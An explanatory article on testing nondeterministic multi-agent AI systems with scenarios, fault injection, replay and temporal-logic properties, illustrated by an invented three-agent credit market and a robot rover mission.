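# Scenario-Based Testing of Multi-Agent Systems: Judging Nondeterministic Runs by the Properties They Preserve

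## Why the same agents do not produce the same run

Scenario-based testing checks software that contains several AI agents. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts by itself. Today it is usually a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. A multi-agent ecosystem is a group of agents, possibly with different owners and underlying models, that act on a shared environment and on one another. Testers run such a system in a scenario, which describes how the test begins and what may happen during it, and then check whether stated properties held. They do this because the older method, which compares a program's output with the expected output, works poorly when the same agents behave differently every time.

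A run is one execution of the whole system, from start to stop. A trace is the recorded sequence of events and states in a run. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) call an agent's trace a "trajectory". Each step records the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and the environment's response. They point out that many failures are visible only in the trajectory.

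In an invented market, three agents share a ledger of 1,000 credits. The buyer starts with 600, the seller with 200 and the refund agent with 200. The run lasts 500 steps, and at each step the system picks one agent at random, which may act or pass. The buyer can offer to buy an item, and the seller can accept, refuse or name another price, always between 10 and 30 credits. About one item in ten arrives faulty, and the buyer can then ask for a refund. The refund agent investigates the request and, if the item was faulty, repays the price from its own account. Only the ledger program moves credits, and it rejects any transfer the payer cannot cover.

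### The classical test case and the oracle problem

A classical test case pairs a fixed input with the exact expected output. To test a program that squares numbers, a tester gives it 7 and checks that it returns 49. To test the market the same way, a tester would start the ledger at 600, 200 and 200, run 500 steps, and compare the final balances with three numbers written down beforehand.

This rests on two assumptions. The first is that the same input always gives the same output, so a mismatch points to a defect rather than chance. The second is that somebody knows the right output before the test begins. Both are so plainly true of squaring that nobody states them.

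Software testers have worried about the second assumption for decades. They call whatever tells them if observed behaviour is acceptable a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden and give it a formal definition. An oracle D is a function that takes a sequence of things done to a system and things observed in response, and returns true or false. (It is a partial function: for some sequences it may return nothing.) They then imagine a perfect oracle G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer, and measure real oracles against it:

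- D is sound if everything it accepts is in fact acceptable: D(a) ⇒ G(a).
- D is complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable: G(a) ⇒ D(a).

Real oracles cannot in general be both. Often there is no written specification to build one from, so a person has to judge each result, which is slow and expensive. Some programs have long been called "non-testable" because they are written to find an answer that nobody has yet.

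Agents are harder to test than a non-testable program, which has a right answer that the tester doesn't know. In the market, there is no single right answer. The buyer might end with 240 credits or 190, depending on what it chose to buy and how the haggling went, and either could be fine. Huo and colleagues describe correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can get different and equally acceptable responses.

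### Where the variation comes from

The first assumption, same input and same output, fails for several separate reasons. Testers can remove some of them at a price.

**Sampling.** A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should remove chance.

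Lowering the temperature delays the point at which two runs diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software issues. For one agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, pairs of runs typically first differed at token 5 under the recommended temperature and at token 56 under temperature zero. But the same change cut the share of issues that this agent resolved from 31.4% to 20.4%. Another model, Devstral-2, showed no significant difference. A tester who sets the temperature to zero to get steadier tests may therefore test a noticeably worse agent than the one that will be deployed.

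**Model serving.** Runs still differ at temperature zero because computers round after each addition, which means the order of additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) returns 0.1. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a far smaller rounding difference is enough to swap their ranking.

The order of additions can change from one request to the next because the load on the server changes. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chip (GPU) splits up its sums. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, rejects the common explanation that a race between the GPU's parallel cores is to blame,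 because the same matrix multiplication, repeated on the same chip with the same data, gives identical bits each time.

The effect is large. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With rewritten routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of them.

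Hardware also affects a model's output. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models at temperature zero under 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. At the point where one pair of answers diverged, the probabilities of the tokens "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% under one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% under another. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic removed the variation on that test. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) fixed the order of additions in the layers that do most of a model's computation, and got bit-identical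 results from those layers on three generations of Nvidia chips.

Someone who runs the servers can therefore remove this source of variation, but no tester runs them in an ecosystem where each agent's owner rents a model from a different company.

A single changed token can change the result of a run as well as its wording. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same agent at temperature zero, on the same fault in the web framework Django, that matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The agent in the first run then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second run it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. These were open models well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the mechanism should, because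 every model that generates text token by token conditions each token on the ones before it.

**Order of acting.** Suppose the buyer in the market has 20 credits, wants an item priced at 30, and is due a refund of 20. If the refund agent acts first, the purchase goes through. If the buyer acts first, the ledger program rejects the purchase, and the buyer may give up on the item. The agents could make the same choices in both cases and still end with different balances.

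The number of possible orders grows very fast. Two agents that take *l* actions each can interleave them in (2*l*)!/(*l*! × *l*!) ways, which for ten actions each is 184,756. For three agents with ten actions each, it is about 5.6 trillion. Many of these orders produce the same outcome, but a tester cannot easily tell in advance which ones don't.

**Live external data.** Agents look up prices, search the web and read the clock, and the results can change between runs. Cooper and colleagues ran into this problem while measuring something else. The standard prompt template of one Llama model inserts today's date. When their test sweeps ran past midnight, the date changed, and answers that would otherwise have matched across GPUs diverged on as many as 37.60% of prompts. This looked like a hardware fault, but the divergence went away when they held the date constant. Holding a stock price or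 another company's website constant is much harder.

**Accumulated state** lets small differences from the other sources persist, though it adds no randomness of its own. An agent's next action depends on everything in its record so far, and earlier actions leave lasting changes in the environment. A seller that lost money on its first three sales may bargain harder for the remaining 490 steps. Huo and colleagues note that agents resolving software issues often take more than 40 steps, and that one flawed step near the start can compound into a failure that appears only at the end.

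Runs of the same agents may differ because their inputs were never really the same. Barr and colleagues count as a stimulus anything that can affect the system under test, including database contents, sensor readings and platform settings. If a tester held all of these fixed, along with the server load, the date, the random draws and the order of turns, perhaps the output would be fixed as well. The classical assumption that the same input gives the same output is therefore probably right in principle, but it doesn't help the tester much, because nobody can record what other users are doing on a rented server and supply it again.

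### How many paths there are

Even with perfect control over the input, a tester would need to know how many different runs there are to check. The most careful count is for an older kind of agent, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which does not generate text. A programmer gives it goals and, for each goal, a list of alternative plans with the conditions under which each applies. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent whose goal is to get home. It catches the train if one is imminent, cycles if the weather is dry and there is a bicycle, and otherwise takes the bus. If the trains turn out to be late, the agent drops that plan and tries another, which is called failure handling.

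They counted the paths through such programs, where a path is one complete sequence of actions, successful or failed. A small program might have 21 goals and 62 actions, with two plans for every goal, two sub-goals for every plan above the lowest level, and goals nested three deep. If no action fails, a goal at the lowest level can succeed in 2 ways, one for each plan. A plan that needs two such goals can succeed in 2 × 2 = 4 ways, so a goal with two such plans can succeed in 8. One level further up, a plan can succeed in 8 × 8 = 64 ways and the top goal in 128.

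If the agent can recover from failures, a goal at the lowest level with plans *a* and *b* can succeed in four ways: *a* works, *b* works, *a* fails and then *b* works, or *b* fails and then *a* works. The extra ways multiply at every level, so the number of successful paths rises from 128 to 6,332,669,231,104. There are also about 18 trillion failed paths.

Failure handling makes an agent's behaviour impossible to list, but it also makes the agent reliable, and programmers who left it out would lose most of what makes these agents useful. In an example with somewhat more branching, with three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan, Winikoff and Cranefield gave each action a 5% chance of failing. The top goal then failed 72% of the time without failure handling and 0.81% of the time with it.

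They acknowledge that their trees are artificially regular, so they also counted paths in a real business workflow from the carmaker Daimler. It had 294,912 successful paths without failure handling. Adding failure handling raised the number to between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰, depending on how many actions each plan contains.

Branch coverage is a less demanding standard than covering every path. It requires only that the tests together take every branch in the program at least once. Winikoff (2017) calculated in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* that the same 62-action program needs 141 tests to meet this standard, not trillions. Disabling failure handling hardly lowers that number, because failure handling mainly multiplies the combinations of branches, and branch coverage does not require testing every combination.

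The figure of 141 offers only limited reassurance, because Winikoff calls branch coverage a minimal requirement and adds that there are arguments for the stricter standard where a system's history affects what it does next. In the market, for example, one test could cover a rejected purchase and another a refund, and both could pass but miss a bug that appears only when a refund follows a rejected purchase.

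Classical test cases face a further problem, because each of the 141 tests has to follow its own chosen path. When Winikoff and Cranefield checked their model on JACK, a commercial platform for BDI agents, they used an input variable to decide which plan came first and which actions failed. By stepping through its values, they produced all 162 paths of a small program. A language model on somebody else's server has no such variable and no finite list of plans. The BDI counts are therefore not an estimate for today's agents, which are, if anything, a harder case.

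### What the exact-balance test does to the market

In the example of the three agents and their 1,000 credits, a tester watches one run, finds nothing wrong, and records the final balances as the expected output. The agents then run twice more.

| Run | Total purchases | Total refunds | Buyer | Seller | Refund agent | Exact-balance test | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 420 | 60 | 240 | 620 | 140 | pass | yes |
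| B | 450 | 40 | 190 | 650 | 160 | fail | yes |
| C | 420 | 60 | 240 | 620 | 140 | pass | no |

In run B the buyer bought a little more and had two faulty items instead of three. Every sale was agreed and every valid complaint got its refund, but the test still rejects the run. The test is incomplete in Barr and colleagues' sense because it rejects correct runs. Refunds can total anything from 0 to 200 credits, and for a refund total of *r*, purchases can total anything from *r* to 600 + *r*. The test therefore accepts only one of up to 201 × 601 = 120,801 possible sets of final balances.

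Run C is more worrying because it shows that the test is also unsound. Only two items were faulty, at 20 credits each, but the refund agent paid for one of them twice. The test passes the run because the total happens to match run A's.

A margin of error only partly fixes the test. If each balance can be off by 50 credits, run B passes, but the test still rejects a run in which the seller holds out for high prices and the buyer sensibly spends only 200 credits in total. It also still passes run C, whatever the margin, because run C's final balances are correct. The fault is in the trace, which shows two payments for a single request.

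## What a scenario fixes and what it leaves to chance

To catch the double payment in run C, a tester has to describe the situation and the rules the agents must keep, and leave the final balances open. This description is called a scenario, and one for the market might look like this.

| Part of the scenario | In the market |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The buyer has 600 credits, the seller 200 and the refund agent 200 |
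| Participants | The three agents, each with its own model and instructions |
| Environment | The ledger program, which alone moves credits |
| Disturbances | None at first; in later tests, the refund agent stops responding from step 200 to step 250 |
| Random elements | Which agent acts next; which items arrive faulty (one in ten) |
| Length | 500 steps |
| Success criteria | The refund agent never pays twice for one item and never pays for a sound one; every valid complaint made before step 400 gets its refund by the end |

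Runs A and B meet these criteria, but run C fails the first. The tester fixes the starting state, the participants, the environment and the length, and draws the random elements from known probabilities. The description omits prices, the number of purchases and the wording of complaints because the agents decide them during the run.

A classical test case is an extreme form of scenario, with no random elements and only one acceptable outcome. A benchmark task, such as one of the software issues in SWE-Bench-Verified, is closer to an ordinary scenario because it accepts any solution that works. But people build benchmarks to compare agents, so every agent gets the same task, and the score usually depends only on the final result. A scenario tester deliberately varies the situation between runs and also checks what happens during each run.

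Testers could instead try to model everything the system may do and derive their tests from that model. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications*, call this model-based testing and argue that it becomes impractical for complex systems of autonomous machines. A model of the market would have to cover every combination of circumstances, including how the buyer may react to a price rise while it waits for a refund. A scenario covers only the circumstances it names, so a collection of scenarios can miss something important. Peleska and colleagues leave the check for such gaps to a separate review, and they know of no broad study that compares the two approaches.

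### The Scenario Specification Language

Peleska and colleagues designed the Scenario Specification Language (SCSL) for systems such as teams of robots. In their main example, a command centre sends rovers into a hazardous area to fetch goods. The area contains exclusion zones, such as cliff edges, which destroy any rover that enters them.

The basic unit of the language is the elementary scenario, which covers one stage of the behaviour of one or more components. Each rover has three: *Approach*, *Pickup* and *Return*. An elementary scenario has parameters (such as which rover it concerns), a precondition for starting, and requirements that must hold while it is active. *Approach* starts when a rover is at its starting point and has received the command to go. It requires the rover to reach the goods eventually and report its arrival, unless the rover enters an exclusion zone, gets stuck,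 breaks down or receives a different command.

Peleska and colleagues let testers write requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a run unfolds, and add rules of the form "when this happens, update that". They allow both because each has drawbacks. Logical formulas can cover every acceptable behaviour without listing them all, but they easily allow some unacceptable ones too. Step-by-step rules are easier to read but may exclude acceptable behaviour.

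A full test combines many elementary scenarios. Each rover goes through *Approach*, *Pickup* and *Return* in sequence, while the other rovers and the command centre run their own scenarios in parallel.

An elementary scenario can either watch the system or act on it, depending on its frame, which lists the values that the test software may change. For example, a scenario may require the command centre to keep sending the "go" command while a rover is still approaching. If the frame is empty, the scenario is an observer and reports a failure whenever the real command centre stops sending the command. If the frame contains the command, the scenario is a stimulator, and the test software sends the command itself, simulating the command centre.

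The test software chooses many of its steps during the run, because nobody can know beforehand which rovers will arrive. Whenever rovers are idle at the goods, the simulated command centre assigns the next item on the list to the one with the lowest number. A script in which rover 1 always fetches item 1 would fail if rover 1 got stuck.

The set of components can change too. SCSL keeps a list of the current participants and their connections, called the collaboration. When a rover enters an exclusion zone, the test software deletes it and its connections from the list. The remaining scenarios can check that a rover still exists before they refer to it. New rovers can also join during the run. A market needs this ability too if an agent from another company may enter halfway through.

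No single rover can succeed or fail at the whole mission, so a separate observer, the emergent property monitor, tracks the communication among all the components and checks whether the group meets the success criteria.

### The rover mission

The command centre sends *n* rovers to fetch *m* items and expects to lose some rovers on the way. The test passes if at least *m* rovers arrive before a first deadline and at least *k* return with an item before a second deadline, where *k* ≤ *m* ≤ *n*. Suppose *n* = 5, *m* = 3 and *k* = 2, with deadlines at 30 and 90 minutes. Here are four invented runs.

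| Run | What happens | Arrived by minute 30 | Back with an item by minute 90 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five rovers arrive; three load items and bring them home | 5 | 3 | pass |
| 2 | One rover gets stuck and one falls off a cliff on the way out; a third breaks down on the way home | 3 | 2 | pass |
| 3 | Only three rovers arrive, and one breaks down while loading; the command centre sends a rover that is already home back for the abandoned item | 3 | 2 | pass |
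| 4 | Two rovers arrive on time and a third at minute 34; all three bring items home | 2 | 3 | fail |

Runs 1 to 3 have little in common apart from the verdict. Even if we ignore routes and times, 16 different sets of rovers could satisfy the arrival requirement. Run 4 fails although it brought home more than run 2. Whether that is the right verdict depends on why the arrival deadline exists. If the deadline is only an early warning, the tester should remove it from the success criteria.

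Such criteria are surprisingly hard to write down exactly. The published formula for arrival counts rovers by their current status, including those marked "returning" or "returned". But a rover that gets stuck on the way out, frees itself and drives home empty also has one of those statuses. With *m* = 3, the formula would therefore accept a run in which two rovers reached the goods and a third turned back.

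Peleska and colleagues ran a smaller version in simulation, with three rovers and three items. The test passed if at least two rovers survived and all the items came back. Five seconds after the start, the test software froze rover 3's GPS position at (5, 1). The rover kept driving and entered an exclusion zone at (5, 4), which destroyed it. About five seconds later, the command centre reassigned rover 3's item to rover 2, and the test passed.

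The observers for rover 3 also reported a pass for *Approach*, *Pickup* and *Return*, even though the rover never reached its item, because each of these requirements makes an exception for rovers that enter an exclusion zone. A tester who read only those three results would not learn that the rover was gone.

Fail verdicts need the same careful interpretation. When the rovers had 20 seconds to reach the items, they passed at distances of 5 and 15 steps but failed at 25. With 10 seconds, they failed at 15. Peleska and colleagues attribute these failures to the scenario, which required the rovers to move faster than they could. Their simplest scenarios did reveal a real fault. When only one route led around an exclusion zone, the rover could not follow it.

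### Generating situations at random

A tester who writes every situation by hand tests only the situations they think of. Random generation can produce others, and the usual method comes from QuickCheck (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a tool for the programming language Haskell. The programmer writes a property that should hold for every input and a generator, a small program that produces random inputs. QuickCheck generates 100 inputs and checks the property on each. If an input breaks the property, QuickCheck prints it as a counterexample.

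Their first example is that joining two lists and reversing the result should give the reversed second list followed by the reversed first. Suppose the programmer mistakenly writes the property with the reversed first list in front. QuickCheck can find a counterexample without anyone working out the expected output for particular lists. It might report [2] and [−2, 1], which give [1, −2, 2] when joined and reversed, while the mistaken property requires [2, 1, −2].

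The quality of the test depends heavily on the generator. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list by generating random lists and discarding those that were out of order. All 100 tests passed, but only 19 used a list with more than one element, because short random lists are far more likely to be in order. A faulty function that worked only on very short lists could easily have passed. They solved the problem with a generator that produces only ordered lists.

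A generator that can produce every value may also almost never produce the ones that matter. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator for whole numbers that returns 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, and so on. It yields a number above 30 about once in two billion draws. The paper's tool lets programmers prove statements about how often a generator produces something, as well as whether it can.

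Random counterexamples are often large and full of irrelevant detail. Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, extended it to look for a smaller input that also fails, a process now known as shrinking. *QuickerCheck* (Krook, Smallbone and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. The tool lists simpler versions of the failing input, tries them in order, moves to the first one that also fails, and repeats until none of them fails.

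Shrinking simplifies a failing input until any further single step would make the program pass, but the result may not be the simplest input that fails. Suppose a sorting program wrongly drops repeated numbers, and the property is that the output must be as long as the input. The program fails on [7, 3, 9, 3, 12]. The tool removes the 7, and the program still fails. Removing the first 3 makes it pass, so the tool puts the 3 back and removes the 9 and then the 12, leaving [3, 3]. The list [0, 0] would be simpler, but a tool that changes one number at a time cannot reach it, because the program passes on both [0, 3] and [3, 0].

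When the input is a whole situation, most randomly generated inputs make no sense. If a generator drew each of the three starting balances at random between 0 and 1,000, they would add up to the required 1,000 credits about once in 2,000 attempts. A useful generator has to build in such constraints, for example by dividing 1,000 credits among the agents at random.

The generator also controls only the beginning of the run, and the agents' choices determine what follows. A tester may want to test what happens when the buyer complains while the refund agent is out of action, but cannot make a real buyer complain at that moment. *FoundationDB*, a 2021 paper about a distributed database, describes a remedy. Developers mark a condition in the code, such as a full buffer, and the test software counts how many runs reached it. If the count is too low, the developers change the workload or the disturbances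 until it rises.

Inputs may also depend on earlier outputs. Li (2022), in *Testing by Dualization*, studied web servers, where a good test request often contains a value that the server produced earlier, such as the time at which a page last changed. When the tester shrinks the test and runs it again, the server produces new times, so the smaller test has to take the value from the new run. Likewise, in the market, a buyer's scripted complaint about "order 57" may refer to a sound item in the next run, or to no item at all, so the script should contain an instruction such as "complain about the first faulty item".

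Chance also interferes with shrinking. If a fault shows up in one run out of five and the tool reruns each smaller scenario only once, a scenario that still contains the fault will pass 80% of the time, and the tool will wrongly discard it. For ordinary programs, the failing input is usually enough to repeat the failure. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) relies on this when it attaches a replayable "witness" to each violation it finds. The starting situation is not enough to repeat a failure in live agents, so the trace has to serve as the witness.

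### Injected disturbances

Many faults matter only when something else has gone wrong, and waiting for that to happen takes too long. Testers therefore cause such problems deliberately, which is called fault injection. In the market, a tester might stop the refund agent from responding, drop a complaint before it arrives, or cut the refund agent's remaining credits from 200 to 10.

Test software can inject a fault wherever one part of the system passes something to another. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed an interceptor between sender and receiver that could drop, delay, duplicate or alter a message without changing the agents. Their experiments covered 100 tasks and more than 29,000 runs. If a run ended before the chosen message was due, they recorded the fault as not applied. Without that record, a tester could mistake a run with no injected fault for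 evidence of resilience.

In all, 15,882 faults took effect, and 80.2% of them ended in task failure. About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. For faults that removed part of a message's content, that share was 76.2%. A message missing some of its evidence can still look valid to the agent that receives it.

The effect of a lost message depended on where it was lost. When the message carried evidence to an agent that checked the work or made the final decision, groups with a flat structure succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than sequential or hierarchical ones, mainly because the evidence could still reach that agent by another route. When an earlier message was lost, the structures differed by less than 0.7 points. A scenario that specifies only "one lost message" therefore leaves out much of what determines the result.

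Testers also need to decide how long a fault lasts. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) presents software that makes an agent's tools fail permanently, briefly or on and off, on a schedule that testers can repeat by reusing its seed. A refund agent that only retries would recover from a brief failure of the ledger program but not a permanent one.

Faults can be realistic or deliberately nasty. The fault model in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* follows the pattern of incidents in 1,774 open-source projects. FoundationDB's engineers held an informal competition to find the toughest bugs. The winning method, according to FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing*, was "swizzle-clogging", which stops the network connections of a random group of machines one by one and then restores them one by one in random order. The share of runs that fail under realistic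 faults gives some idea of what to expect in use, while a failure under nasty faults shows that a bug exists but is little evidence of how often users would meet it.

Too many faults can make a test less useful. *FoundationDB* warns that an excessive fault rate can confine the system to a small set of states. For instance, if the refund agent is down for most of the run, testers will learn very little about refunds.

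A disturbance may also make the original success criteria impossible to meet. A refund agent with 10 credits cannot repay 30. The tester has to decide what behavior would be acceptable instead, perhaps telling the buyer about the delay and paying once the agent has the money. FoundationDB's developers apply a similar idea to failures of whole machines. They break the simulated hardware badly enough to stop the database, restore the hardware to a state from which the database should be able to recover, and check that it does.

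### Reproducing a failed run

A developer who wants to fix the double payment needs to reproduce it, and the simplest aid is a seed. A computer usually calculates its "random" numbers one after another from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the market records its seed, a tester can repeat the order of turns and the faults in the items.

Suppose the market takes all its random numbers from one sequence, including a number for each item sold to decide whether it is faulty. If the buyer buys one extra item in a rerun with the same sequence, every later draw shifts by one place, which changes the order of turns. Using separate sequences for turns and faulty items would keep the extra purchase from disturbing the turns.

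In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) show how much the treatment of random numbers can affect whether a rerun matches the original. They reran the agent code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the declared settings restored, 42 runs matched the originals. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the extra matches concerned printed output. When only database changes and test results were compared, the gap shrank from 26 runs to four, with one run undetermined. In another comparison, the same call returned the same response but changed the database differently, which a tester who compared only responses would have missed.

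FoundationDB's developers went much further and made the entire test repeatable, a method called deterministic simulation. They built the simulator before the database. It runs the real database code for many servers in a single process, with a simulated network, disks and clock. The developers also avoided running code in parallel threads, so the order of events never depends on the processor. When a run fails, they can add more logging and repeat it exactly. The simulated clock can skip idle periods, so long runs take less real time.

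*FoundationDB* reports more than 500,000 disk-years of use in Apple's CloudKit service without any data corruption. But the simulator cannot reliably detect performance problems, and it cannot test software that isn't written in the developers' own programming language. Several bugs arose because the real operating system guaranteed less than the developers had thought. They responded by avoiding outside software where they could, and they replaced Apache Zookeeper with their own code.

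Testers of a multi-agent ecosystem rarely have that option, because the most important outside component is the language model. A seed repeats the simulated world but not a remote model's answers, which can change with the load on the provider's server even at temperature zero. Some providers accept a seed, but *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) treats it as useful information about the test, not as a guarantee. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports exact repetition from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, but running the local model does not test the larger hosted model that the agent may use in practice.

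The alternative is to record the model's answers. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) stores whatever crosses the boundary between an agent's ordinary code and its unpredictable surroundings, including model responses and tool results. A full replay takes these from the record and makes no model calls. For run C, it would reproduce the double payment every time, but it would not show what the refund agent might do in another run.

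Chawla and Koul's main method, cut-point replay, takes some responses from the record and runs the rest of the system live. Suppose a developer changes the ledger program so that it rejects a second payment for the same request. The test can feed the changed program the refund agent's recorded decisions and check that the second payment fails. In a trial on six recorded failures, such tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code in every case. The trial was small and used simulated models, so it mainly shows that the replay mechanism works.

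Recorded answers become less useful as soon as the new run differs from the recorded one. For example, the refund agent's next recorded message may thank the buyer for waiting and confirm a payment that the new ledger program has just rejected. A live agent might have noticed the rejection and explained it. *Replayable Financial Agents* notes the same problem with recorded tool results: if the agent makes a different tool call, there is no recorded result to return, and the tester needs a rule for what happens next.

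Testers can also write the model's answers themselves. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared responses. In one of their tests, an agent helps a driver book an appointment for winter tyres. The mock handles the greeting and the vehicle check, and then the real model takes over for the part being tested. The test checks the trace for whether the agent called the booking tool with the right appointment number.

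Mocks are fast and cheap, and they can put an agent into a situation that a real model would seldom produce. In the market, a mocked refund agent could try to pay twice in every run, which is a good way to test the ledger program but cannot show whether a real refund agent would ever try. Kohl and colleagues similarly warn that testers learn little about how real components work together from tests that mock every interacting component. To find out how often real agents pay twice, a tester has to run them live many times and accept that every run may be different.

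## What it means for a property to be preserved

Since every live run may be different, a tester needs a criterion that many different runs can meet. A property is such a criterion, a statement that is true or false of a trace. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines a property as a set of traces. The set contains every acceptable trace, and a program has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

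A classical test case also defines a set of traces, but all of them must have the same result. The exact-balance test accepts runs A and C but not run B, while the rule that the refund agent never pays twice for one item accepts A and B but not C.

A property can meet this definition and still be a poor test. For example, the set of all possible traces is a property, but every run satisfies it. If a property is too loose, a tester can add another and accept only the traces that belong to both sets.

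### Five rules for the ledger

Testers often describe these sets in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds a few expressions about time to ordinary logic. Each one looks forward from a particular state in the trace:

- "Always *p*" is true if *p* holds in that state and in every later one.
- "Eventually *p*" is true if *p* holds in that state or in at least one later one.
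- "Within *k* steps *p*" is true if *p* holds in that state or in one of the next *k*.
- "*p* until *q*" is true if *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds in every state before that.

Logicians write G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". They could do without G, because "always *p*" means the same as "not eventually not *p*".

In the market, an order opens when the buyer makes an offer for an item and closes when the seller receives payment or refuses. Let *b*, *s* and *r* be the balances of the buyer, the seller and the refund agent, and let *i* be any item. The arrow in "*p* → *q*" means "if *p*, then *q*".

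| Kind of property | In the market | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The credits add up to 1,000 | always (*b* + *s* + *r* = 1,000) |
| Ordering rule | No item gets a refund unless the buyer ordered it earlier | always (refund(*i*) → earlier order(*i*)) |
| Progress with a deadline | Every order closes within 20 steps | always (order(*i*) → within 20 steps closed(*i*)) |
| Bounded quantity | The refund agent pays at most once for an item | always (payments(*i*) ≤ 1) |
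| Recovery | Within 50 steps of the end of an outage, no complaint is overdue, and none becomes overdue again | always (outage ends → within 50 steps always (overdue = 0)) |

"Earlier" in the ordering rule refers to a previous point in the trace. If the rule were written as "no refund for *i* until order for *i*", it would fail any run in which the buyer never orders item *i*, because "until" also requires its second event to happen.

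The recovery formula has a similar problem because it suits only scenarios with a single outage, such as the one from step 200 to step 250. If the refund agent went down again at step 400, the new backlog would violate the inner "always" and count as a failure to recover from the first outage. The tester would have to limit that "always" to the period before the next outage.

An evaluator can check an invariant one state at a time, but checking an ordering rule requires the history. Many security rules are ordering rules. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that must not send anything over the network once it has read a file. Neither action violates the rule on its own, so the evaluator has to check the order in which they occurred.

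A rule about a whole run can fail even when each state is acceptable on its own. Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, part of a tutorial on a specification language, describes two servers that go offline in turn. At least one server is online in each of the four states, so the invariant "some server is online" holds. The stronger rule that one particular server stays online throughout fails, because each server is offline in one of the states.

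Testers can often turn a rule about history into an invariant by storing the history in the state. The bounded quantity in the table works this way. Testers can't tell from a single payment of 20 credits whether it is the second for the same item, but they can if the state includes a payment counter for each item. Run C fails as soon as a counter reaches 2.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider sort properties by what it takes to violate them. Informally, a safety property rules out some "bad thing", such as two processes using the same resource at once. A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually, such as a program finishing its work or a server answering each request.

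The formal definitions depend on whether a partial trace can still be continued so that it satisfies the property. Let σ be a complete trace, σᵢ its first *i* states, α any finite beginning, and β any continuation.

- *P* is a safety property if every trace outside *P* goes wrong at some definite point, after which nothing can put it right: for every σ ∉ *P* there is an *i* such that σᵢβ ∉ *P* for every β.
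- *P* is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever beyond rescue: for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ *P*.

A ledger total of 980 at step 40 violates the invariant no matter what happens afterwards, so the invariant is a safety property. "Every order eventually closes" is a liveness property, because an order that has been open for 400 steps could still close on the next.

A finite run can therefore refute a "never" property but not an "eventually" property. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) shows this limit in software that checks an agent's tool calls before they take effect and can block a call that breaks an ordering rule. One of the paper's example rules requires every search to lead eventually to a citation. No single call can break that rule, so the software has to postpone such checks until the agent has finished.

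Adding a deadline removes the difficulty. If an order is still open after its 20 steps, no later event can satisfy the rule. "Every order closes within 20 steps" is therefore a safety property in the formal sense, although most people would call it a requirement for progress. All five rules in the table are safety properties.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the deadline. An order that closes after 21 steps now fails, just as one that never closes does. A tester who sets the deadline by watching a few runs may only be recording how fast the agents were in those runs. It is better to base the deadline on a need, such as how long a buyer can reasonably wait.

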